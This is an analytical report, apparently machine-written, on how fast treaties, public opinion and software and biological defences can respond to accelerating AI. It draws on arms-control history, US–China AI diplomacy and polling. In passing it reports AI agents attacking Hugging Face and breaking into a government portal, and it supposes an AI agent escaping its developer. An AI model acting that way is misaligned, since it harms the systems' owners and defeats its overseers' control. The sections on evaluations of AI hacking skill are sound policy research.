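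An AI treaty would probably be more like the chemical case than the missile case. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or serving customers. Checks built into the chips might help, if they existed. Rules on how armies use AI would be even harder to verify, since nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what a machine recommended.

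### Ratification and the number of parties

A country that signs a treaty usually isn't bound by it until ratification, which in the United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban seven weeks after the signing. It took more than four years to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban.

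The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Nine of them haven't, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no single government could hold it up for long.

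Bargaining is also easier with fewer parties. American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the final text of the Partial Test Ban in Moscow in ten days. Other countries then joined the finished treaty. Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, so a first agreement might need only two governments.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also tighten limits on chemicals it already covers in response to new evidence. The change normally binds all parties six months after they receive formal notice, without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. An AI treaty could similarly let its members lower a computing-power threshold by vote. That would considerably shorten later responses but wouldn't speed up the first one.

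Some of these steps run on calendar time. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not enter into force until two years after it opened for signature, however quickly countries ratified it. Leaders' summits and elections also have set dates, and elections can replace the people who made a deal. Bargaining, by contrast, responds to events, which can slow it down as well as speed it up.

### Did the Cuban Missile Crisis produce the test ban?

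The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the usual example of a treaty sped up by a shock. Negotiators had spent four years without reaching agreement when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962. After it ended, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in under eight months and signed the test ban in just over nine.

In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and British proposed almost the same limited test ban that the Soviets accepted in 1963, and the Soviets turned it down. The dates suggest that the crisis was decisive in changing their minds, but other things had changed too. Both sides had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk, and the Soviet Union was falling out with China, which was building its own bomb.

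The crisis probably sped up the political decision a lot, perhaps by years, but it didn't solve the problem of verification. The two sides were still arguing about the number of inspections in the spring of 1963, and a treaty covering underground tests took another 33 years. A shock can lead governments to accept an option that is already available, but it can't supply a missing technology.

The treaty that followed Chernobyl is a clearer example. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments signed a convention requiring countries to notify others of such accidents, and it entered into force a month later. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on this in 1985, which gave the drafters a starting point. Members had to do little under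 the convention, and only three states had to join for it to take effect.

Shocks can also stop talks. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which led to the collapse of a summit where leaders had hoped to make progress on a test ban. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States never ratified it. The effect of a shock seems to depend on whether both sides see it as a shared danger or as one side's hostile act. An AI agent that escapes from its developer might look like either, depending on where it goes.

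### AI diplomacy since 2023

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to follow in 2027. The gaps between the first four were about six, nine and twelve months, so the summits have become less frequent while AI progress has sped up. None produced a binding agreement, but they led to useful work such as the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives governments a common account of the evidence.

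The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. Its committee began work in April 2022 and governments adopted the text just over two years later, in May 2024, which is quick for a treaty. It opened for signature that September and takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. A year after it opened, more than a dozen governments had signed but none had ratified. The treaty mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law where public authorities use AI, and it exempts national security, so even full ratification would do little about the risk of war or of losing control of AI.

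The United Nations moved at a similar speed. In September 2024 its members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue among governments. They took 11 months to settle the terms and almost six more to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States voted against the appointments. The first dialogue was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules. The nearest precedent is the UN's climate panel, founded in 1988. Governments signed a general climate convention four years later, but binding limits on emissions did not take effect until 2005.

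The next fixed date is the G20 summit of large economies in Manchester in November 2027. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude an AI safety pact there, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. An official described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", like the group of countries planning security guarantees for Ukraine. That group has not finished its plans after nearly two years. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in April 2009 when it agreed to tighten financial regulation, less than seven months after Lehman Brothers failed. But by then the banks had collapsed, and many of the institutions needed for the response already existed.

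### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports this as their first dialogue on the subject under the trade mechanism. The two countries had already held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

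On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. That was 66 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack. The attack may have made agreement easier, but the two leaders had already planned to meet. The result was also modest, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

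The United States and China promised another exchange, which the White House said would happen "by November 2026" and China's State Council said would happen "in November 2026" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had already said that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The date followed the diplomatic calendar, since Shenzhen was hosting a summit of Pacific countries.

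It isn't clear whether that exchange took place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, and they did discuss AI. But five days later, a photo caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, both governments had confirmed the 27th as the date, but there is no confirmation that officials met that day. So whether the promise was kept on time depends on whether the leaders' conversation counts.

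The conversation did produce one understanding. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This broadens Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

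The incident channel also lacks details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, says there was too little time in September to settle them. It expected the November talks to cover what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how soon, and what happens if one side doesn't report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* raises the same questions about a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and also asks who will staff each end of the line.

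The Cold War is a rough guide to how long that takes. The 1963 hotline needed no definition of a crisis, because the leaders could decide for themselves when to use it. The superpowers did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel could open as quickly as the hotline did, but agreeing on what each side must report could take much longer. Even a channel without reporting rules would be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, a phone call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

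A full treaty looks distant. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he opposes any form of global regulation. The US and China are also competing over AI chips, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to them.

### What six months would cost

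One view is that faster AI leaves no time for treaties. If talks began today and AI did not affect their pace, AI progress arriving six months earlier would leave negotiators six months less, or one and a half doublings of the time horizon if it doubles every four months.

How much that matters depends on the deadline. Suppose seven sets of talks began today and took as long as the seven treaties in the table, and the dangerous capability was due in five years. Three treaties would be in force by then: the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Partial Test Ban. If the capability came six months sooner, only the ABM Treaty would be in force in time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would be about two weeks late and the test ban about five months late. If the capability were due in ten years, its coming six months sooner would not change which treaties were in force in time. These seven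 cases illustrate the effect but are far too few for a forecast.

The opposite view is that governments won't start serious talks until AI has frightened them. In the VOA article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council predicts that deadly AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He doesn't welcome this, and wants governments to work out beforehand how such errors could start a war. But if he is right about what moves governments, treaties are triggered by AI milestones, and a six-month shift would do no harm.

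The events of 2026 suggest something in between. If OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face six months earlier, Trump and Xi could have announced their channel about four months earlier, at their previous summit in Beijing, assuming they would have reacted the same way in May. Responsiveness would then be about 0.7, and the wait between the break-in and the channel would be a little under two months longer. An earlier accident would not have brought Burnham's pact forward, because the Manchester summit would still be in November 2027.

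If AI progress speeds up, a treaty loses lead time even when an accident prompts talks immediately. Suppose an accident in month 12 starts talks that take 54 months, about as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty took, and the dangerous capability is due in month 72. The treaty is ready in month 66, six months early. If AI then speeds up enough for the capability to arrive in month 66, the accident happens in month 11. The talks still take 54 months, so the treaty is ready in month 65, only one month early.

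The alarm argument is therefore strongest for small agreements, such as a hotline or a duty to report accidents, which governments can conclude within months of a scare. It is much weaker for treaties that limit what companies or armies may build, because these need years of work on verification. An accident might persuade governments to fund that work, but they would still have to wait for the results. The seismologists of 1976 began their verification work two decades before governments signed the treaty that needed it.

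## How quickly does the public come to understand AI risk?

Most people hear of an important new AI product within months, and worry about AI can rise just as quickly. People take longer to understand the risks and to form a firm view of what governments should do. In the United States, which has the best polling, concern jumped in the eight months after ChatGPT came out and has changed little overall since.

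Someone can worry about AI without knowing much about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and describes the larger danger by referring to the film *Terminator*. To have a settled policy preference, a person must also want something specific and still want it a few months later.

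### Awareness and concern since 2021

Awareness spreads fastest. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, 58% of American adults in a Pew poll said they had heard of it. Awareness of AI in general has since levelled off. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 78% of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in February and March 2026, and 76% in June and July.

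Changes in concern are harder to track. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare because most surveys ask a question only once. Four pollsters have each asked Americans a question repeatedly with the same wording. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers the longest period. Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) ask whether AI does more harm than good. YouGov (2023) began asking in April 2023 how concerned people are that AI will end the human race.

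| Share of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | | | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
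| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | | | | | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

Pew surveyed about 11,000 people in 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and about 11,000 in August 2023. Concern rose by 14 points between the two surveys. ChatGPT was probably the main cause, though GPT-4 also came out in those months, and leading scientists and AI executives warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. In the three years since, the share of people who are concerned has stayed within two points of 52%.

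Although the total stayed steady, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same period. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

The share of people concerned about human extinction from AI fell and then recovered. It was 46% in YouGov's first survey, of 20,810 people, and 43% seven months later in a survey of 1,989 (YouGov 2023). MarketingProfs reports that it was down to 36% by the end of 2024, in a sample of 1,110. It was 43% in June 2025 (YouGov 2025) and then 45% in a survey of 1,099 people (YouGov 2026). The later samples have margins of error of about four points, so the fall and the recovery are probably real, but the smaller changes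 may not be. Over three years, concern returned to about its starting level, while the tasks that AI could do grew from minutes of human work to about 12 hours.

A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* calls the question ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might still say they are very concerned because it would be so terrible.

### Did the events of 2026 change opinion?

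Only Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the attack on Hugging Face and AI executives' warnings in the autumn, and the answers hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the events had no effect, because the question is about daily life, and an attack on a website for AI developers doesn't affect most people's daily lives.

In the same September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 28-point gap from YouGov's 45% in April can't be read as a rise of that size, because YouGov asked about the end of the human race, which is a stronger idea than a possible threat to survival. Also, 18% of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", while about 2% gave Quinnipiac no opinion. Polls with other wording produced very different numbers. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, in The Pulse of NH, reports an ABC, Washington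 Post and Ipsos poll in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of voters called extinction likely before the attack.

In Jain's poll of 3,008 voters, 27% thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of that 27% therefore cared more about other issues. A politician who wants to be re-elected has more reason to act on the 6% figure than on the 27%.

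### What people know

The share of Americans who say they understand the basics of how AI works rose from 50% in late 2024 to 59% in July 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 people. But when asked which of 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average. Guessing would get about half right if everyone had to choose an answer.

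Using AI doesn't seem to improve people's understanding of it much. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge," said Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers. There is no earlier score, so how fast knowledge grows is unknown, but a score near 50% almost four years after ChatGPT suggests slow growth.

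Answers within a single survey can also conflict. In an October 2025 poll of 1,770 adults described in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control, so at least 24% said both. A person who is very unsure might call both outcomes "somewhat likely", but a legislator can't act on that view.

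### What people want governments to do

In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 75% of respondents wanted more AI regulation, and in September Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development. But 30% told YouGov they were unsure whether federal law should block state laws, the question that has held up the FRONTIER Act in Congress. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% had no answer.

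Polls on slowing AI also disagree. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that in mid-September, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted to stop it completely. In a Quinnipiac poll by the end of the month, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. "Pause", "stop" and "slow down" evidently mean different things to people, and many may have been considering them for the first time.

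Annenberg tested how settled these views are by asking 1,241 people the same questions twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between people's first and second answers was between 0.55 and 0.66 on the four questions it reports, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Careless answering explains some of the shortfall, but many people evidently changed their minds.

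Opinion changed most on data centres. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. A few months earlier, in the March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults described in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026), people who opposed data centres mainly cited local concerns such as electricity costs, water use and noise.

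More information doesn't automatically lead to support for a policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed survey answers about EU rules and found that awareness depended on how much people sought out information, whereas support for regulation depended more on trust, perceived risk and whether they thought existing rules were adequate.

### Four accounts of how opinion changes

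In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much they would have to give up to solve it. They become discouraged or bored, and their interest declines. Finally, the issue gets little attention for a long time, although agencies set up during the alarm often survive. The fall in concern about extinction during 2023 and 2024 fits this cycle well, but the full recovery by April 2026 looks more like the start of a second one.

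A one-off shift would start the cycle of public interest earlier without changing its length. A faster pace would bring alarming events closer together, but people would still lose interest as quickly as they do now. For example, if interest lasts nine months after each event, the public ignores AI for three months of the year when events come every twelve months, but never loses interest when they come every eight. This could be an advantage of faster progress, unless people get used to the alarms.

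The political scientist John Kingdon wrote in the 1980s about focusing events, such as disasters, that push a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland later defined them as sudden, fairly rare, actually or potentially harmful, and known to officials and the public at about the same time. The Hugging Face attack roughly fits this definition, but the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal doesn't, because the government learned of it three months late. Kingdon thought such events rarely succeed alone and mostly strengthen a concern that people already have. Under a one-off shift, the event comes earlier by the full amount, but any concern that was growing slowly for other reasons has had less time to grow. Under a faster pace, the lost time increases with each later event.

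In Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model (1995), public opinion reacts to policy. If P* is the amount of regulation people want and P is the amount they have, their demand for more is R = P* − P. A frightening AI product raises P*. A new law raises P, so demand falls even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. If AI progress shifts three months earlier and the law's date stays fixed, demand rises three months earlier and stays high for three months longer, which puts more pressure on legislators. If the pace of AI progress increases, P* may keep climbing while P stays the same until the next law. A weak law may also reduce demand, because the public may notice that a law has passed without noticing how little it does.

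Shifts in public opinion about AI can also reflect party loyalty. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president explains this reversal more easily than developments in AI do, since those were the same for both groups.

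Finally, opinion can change as one generation replaces another. Ronald Inglehart argued in the 1970s that people form their basic values when young and mostly keep them. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, roughly 1.5% of the adult population. Even if every new adult were worried about AI and none of the people they replaced had been, concern would rise by only about 1.5 points a year, so generational replacement can't explain Pew's 14-point jump in eight months. It may matter later if today's worried young adults stay worried. Faster AI progress doesn't make people reach adulthood sooner, so this part of opinion has a responsiveness of about 0.

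### Nuclear power after three accidents

Nuclear power has a much longer polling record. CBS News polls asked Americans whether they approved of building more nuclear plants.

| Survey | Recent event | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | none | 69% |
| April 1979 | partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | 46% |
| Spring 1986 | Chernobyl explosion, Soviet Union | 34% |
| July 2008 | none | 57% |
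| March 2011 | meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan | 43% |

Surveys taken within weeks of the accidents already showed alarm. Approval recovered much more slowly after the first two accidents, taking until 2008 to rise from 34% to 57%, but it recovered quickly after Fukushima. Gallup, which asks a slightly different question, found 57% in favour of nuclear energy days before that accident and 57% again a year later. Support then fell to 44% in 2016 without any new accident, when oil and gas were cheap, and was 61% by 2025.

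These numbers show changes in feeling but are weak evidence of understanding. In 2014, more than half a century after the first commercial reactors, Pew found that 65% of American scientists favoured building more nuclear plants, against 45% of the public. Decades of experience had not brought the two groups to agreement, though they may have weighed the same facts differently or trusted the industry to different degrees.

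Public opinion also affected the outcome less than the table might suggest. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, because costs had risen and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected.

### Legislators and AI company employees

Legislators can learn faster than the public, because experts will come to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate committee in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Senate leaders held nine closed forums on AI that autumn and published a policy roadmap in May 2024. Two and a half years later the United States still has no comprehensive AI law, so a lack of briefings is not the main obstacle.

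In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and by December 2025 more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. With more campaigners, it could have reached them sooner. But each election replaces some of the legislators who have learned about AI, and faster AI progress doesn't change when elections are held.

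One objection to slowing AI that Grace (2022) reports hearing, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that regulators are ignorant about advanced AI partly because everyone is. If nobody can teach legislators about systems that don't exist yet, their learning has to wait for those systems and would come earlier if AI progress sped up.

Employees of AI companies see new models months before anyone else. In July 2026 some of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". About two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in a blog post, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The public reacts to products and accidents, so it starts reacting at release or later. Insiders' warnings could therefore start the public debate earlier, if people believe them. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders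 of AI companies, but it didn't ask about employees.

### Does an earlier alarm help?

Some people argue that showing the public powerful AI early is good for safety because it draws attention sooner. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes producing compelling demonstrations of risk. ChatGPT is the best example of early release. If OpenAI had held it back and released it with GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4 would have been just as capable on the same date, but politicians would have started paying attention three and a half months later.

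That argument works when a product appears earlier but the underlying technology doesn't. ChatGPT also drew investment into the field, which may have used up some of the time gained. In a uniform speedup, the technology also arrives earlier, so under a one-off shift the earlier alarm gives no extra time.

The main objection is that people can pay attention to AI risk without understanding it. As a made-up example, suppose a new kind of AI product alarms the public within 3 months, people need 36 months to form a settled view of what to do about it, and a dangerous version arrives after 48 months. A one-off shift in AI timelines leaves that 48-month gap unchanged, so people have 12 months to spare. If AI progress becomes 1.5 times as fast, the dangerous version arrives after 32 months. The public is still alarmed in time, but it forms a settled view four months too late, so legislators have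 to choose a policy while voters are frightened and undecided.

How much the public needs to understand depends on the policy. People didn't need to know how a rifle works to support New Zealand's ban on semi-automatics, and they can support independent safety standards without knowing how to test a model. They need to know more to judge whether a pause would help, or whether a weak federal law is worth losing stronger state laws. Organised public deliberation might shorten the 36 months, but someone would have to pay for it before the alarm.

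## Which defences against AI-enabled attacks need calendar time?

Defences need calendar time when they depend on medical trials and factories, when many separate owners have to install them, or when machines have to stop for the work. A company can repair its own online service within days, but getting a similar repair into every office, hospital and water plant takes months or years.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

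A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in. Someone has to find it and report it to the software's maintainers, who write and release a fix, called a patch. Then every owner of an affected computer has to install the patch.

| Step | Recent duration | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | hours to days with AI | computing power |
| Checking and reporting it | weeks to many months | people who can confirm that it is real |
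| Writing the fix | about two weeks once someone takes it up | maintainers' time |
| Releasing the fix | the same day to about a month | testing and release schedules |
| Installing it | typically 43 to 87 days, and years for some machines | owners |

AI has changed the search for flaws most. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so they could fix their software before such models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older model.

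Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
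| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one reported flaw in eight. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step on its side, and that it lacks the capacity to report many flaws it knows to be real. It sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, takes a harsher view. It points out that Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws marks only 217 as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. By either count, people fixed far fewer flaws than the models found.

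Open-source maintainers are overloaded with security reports. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security messages a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Poor reports add to the load. VulnCheck says the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

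In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them. The average leaves out the unpatched flaws, so the typical repair probably takes a good deal longer. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

A finished security fix can still wait for a scheduled release date. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so a finished fix waits about two weeks on average, though the company can release an urgent one at any time.

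Installing patches is slower, and it isn't improving. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations found a median time of 43 days in 2025 to fully patch a flaw that attackers were already using, up from 32 the year before. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. The rating company Moody's, using different data, found a median of 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

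Attackers are much quicker. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that attacks on the serious flaws tracked by the security company Rapid7 in the third quarter of 2026 began three days after disclosure on average. Google's estimate of the average time to the first attack was 63 days for 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* estimates it at minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically began before a patch existed. Installing patches faster can't prevent those attacks. Most of the fall from 63 days came before AI models were any good at hacking, so AI can't be its main cause.

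### Old software and industrial machines

Many companies run old versions of a program because upgrading could break something else. A fix for the current version doesn't help them until someone rewrites it for the old one. IBM and Red Hat run a service that does this, and Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the service has found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws. IBM and Red Hat did not say how long the work took. Customers can apply these fixes without upgrading first, which removes one cause of delay, but other companies have to wait for the public release.

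The controllers that run pumps, valves and production lines often stay in place for 15 years or more. The owner may be able to install a security fix only during a shutdown, and a large chemical plant may shut down completely only once every few years. Some makers have stopped supporting the equipment, so its security flaws will remain until the owner replaces it.

Even ordinary software can keep a flaw for a long time. In late 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a component that thousands of programs use to keep records. In 2022, a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, partly because many owners don't know that their software contains Log4j.

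### Repairs written by AI

AI systems can already write fixes for many software flaws. In the final of a US military research contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them, averaging about 45 minutes per task. Google DeepMind reported that October that its repair agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed each one.

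The largest figure since then comes from Anthropic. In the first three weeks of a new business product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model less skilled at hacking than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says patching went faster than in its open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code. It did not say how many of the fixes later caused problems.

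These results show that writing a patch need not take two weeks. But a patch may pass every available test and still break something the tests don't cover, or block one way of exploiting a flaw and leave others open. A contest with planted flaws has tests that match them, while a volunteer handling an unfamiliar bug report may have no tests for it. So AI speeds up patch writing most where the same organisation owns the code, can test it and decides when to install the fix.

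### The adaptation window

A dangerous AI skill usually appears first in a few models whose developers control who can use them, and later in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and whose safeguards users can remove. The adaptation window is the time between these two points.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments should do more to help society cope with dangerous uses of AI, as well as limiting what AI can do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner called the time between a new AI ability first appearing and becoming widely available the "adaptation buffer". She reasoned that matching a given level of ability becomes much cheaper within a few years, so governments can't keep it out of reach forever without intrusive controls. They can use the buffer to strengthen defences, and can lengthen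 it by postponing open releases or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

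AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and it tested few open models. It also warned that open models might not soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview made. A later evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart partly supports this warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 on offensive tasks but could not complete the hardest ones. The window for the newest skills may therefore be longer than seven months.

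A one-off shift leaves the window as long as before, so defenders lose time only on work with a fixed date, such as replacing old controllers under a budget already set for 2028. If all AI progress instead runs 1.5 times as fast, the window shrinks from 4–7 months to about 2.7–4.7 months. The table compares this with rough repair times. Each repair time assumes that maintainers use the full 90 days that convention allows, then adds the median time owners take to install a fix.

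| Repair | Time needed | Window of 4 to 7 months | Window of 2.7 to 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company fixes its own online service | 2 weeks | in time | in time |
| 90 days to write, 43 days to install | 4.4 months | in time unless the window is near its shortest | in time only if the window is near its longest |
| 90 days to write, 87 days to install | 5.8 months | in time only if the window is near its longest | too late |
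| Plants that can install only at a shutdown every 24 months | up to 24 months | 17 to 29% of plants in time | 11 to 19% of plants in time |

In the last row, the fix is ready when the window opens, and shutdown dates are spread evenly over the two years. Most plants install it too late even at today's pace, so the speedup makes their position only somewhat worse. Ordinary businesses, in the middle rows, lose the most because they can just about keep up now.

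Half of all owners take longer than the median, and an attacker needs only one of them. But developers can choose part of the window. If a developer holds back a model for six months while defenders prepare, that delay need not shrink when research speeds up, though competitors may make it harder to maintain.

### Biological defences

The AISI estimate covers only hacking, and nobody has measured a comparable window for AI that could help someone make a biological weapon. Toner thought in early 2025 that this window had already opened for help with known pathogens.

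Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Software screens the sequences quickly. In 2025 Microsoft researchers described a gap in such software, after working with several suppliers for about ten months to close it. Getting nearly every supplier in every country to take part can't be hurried, but it is necessary because a buyer refused by one company can try another. In May 2025 a presidential order gave American officials 90 days to revise the federal screening rules, and they missed the deadline.

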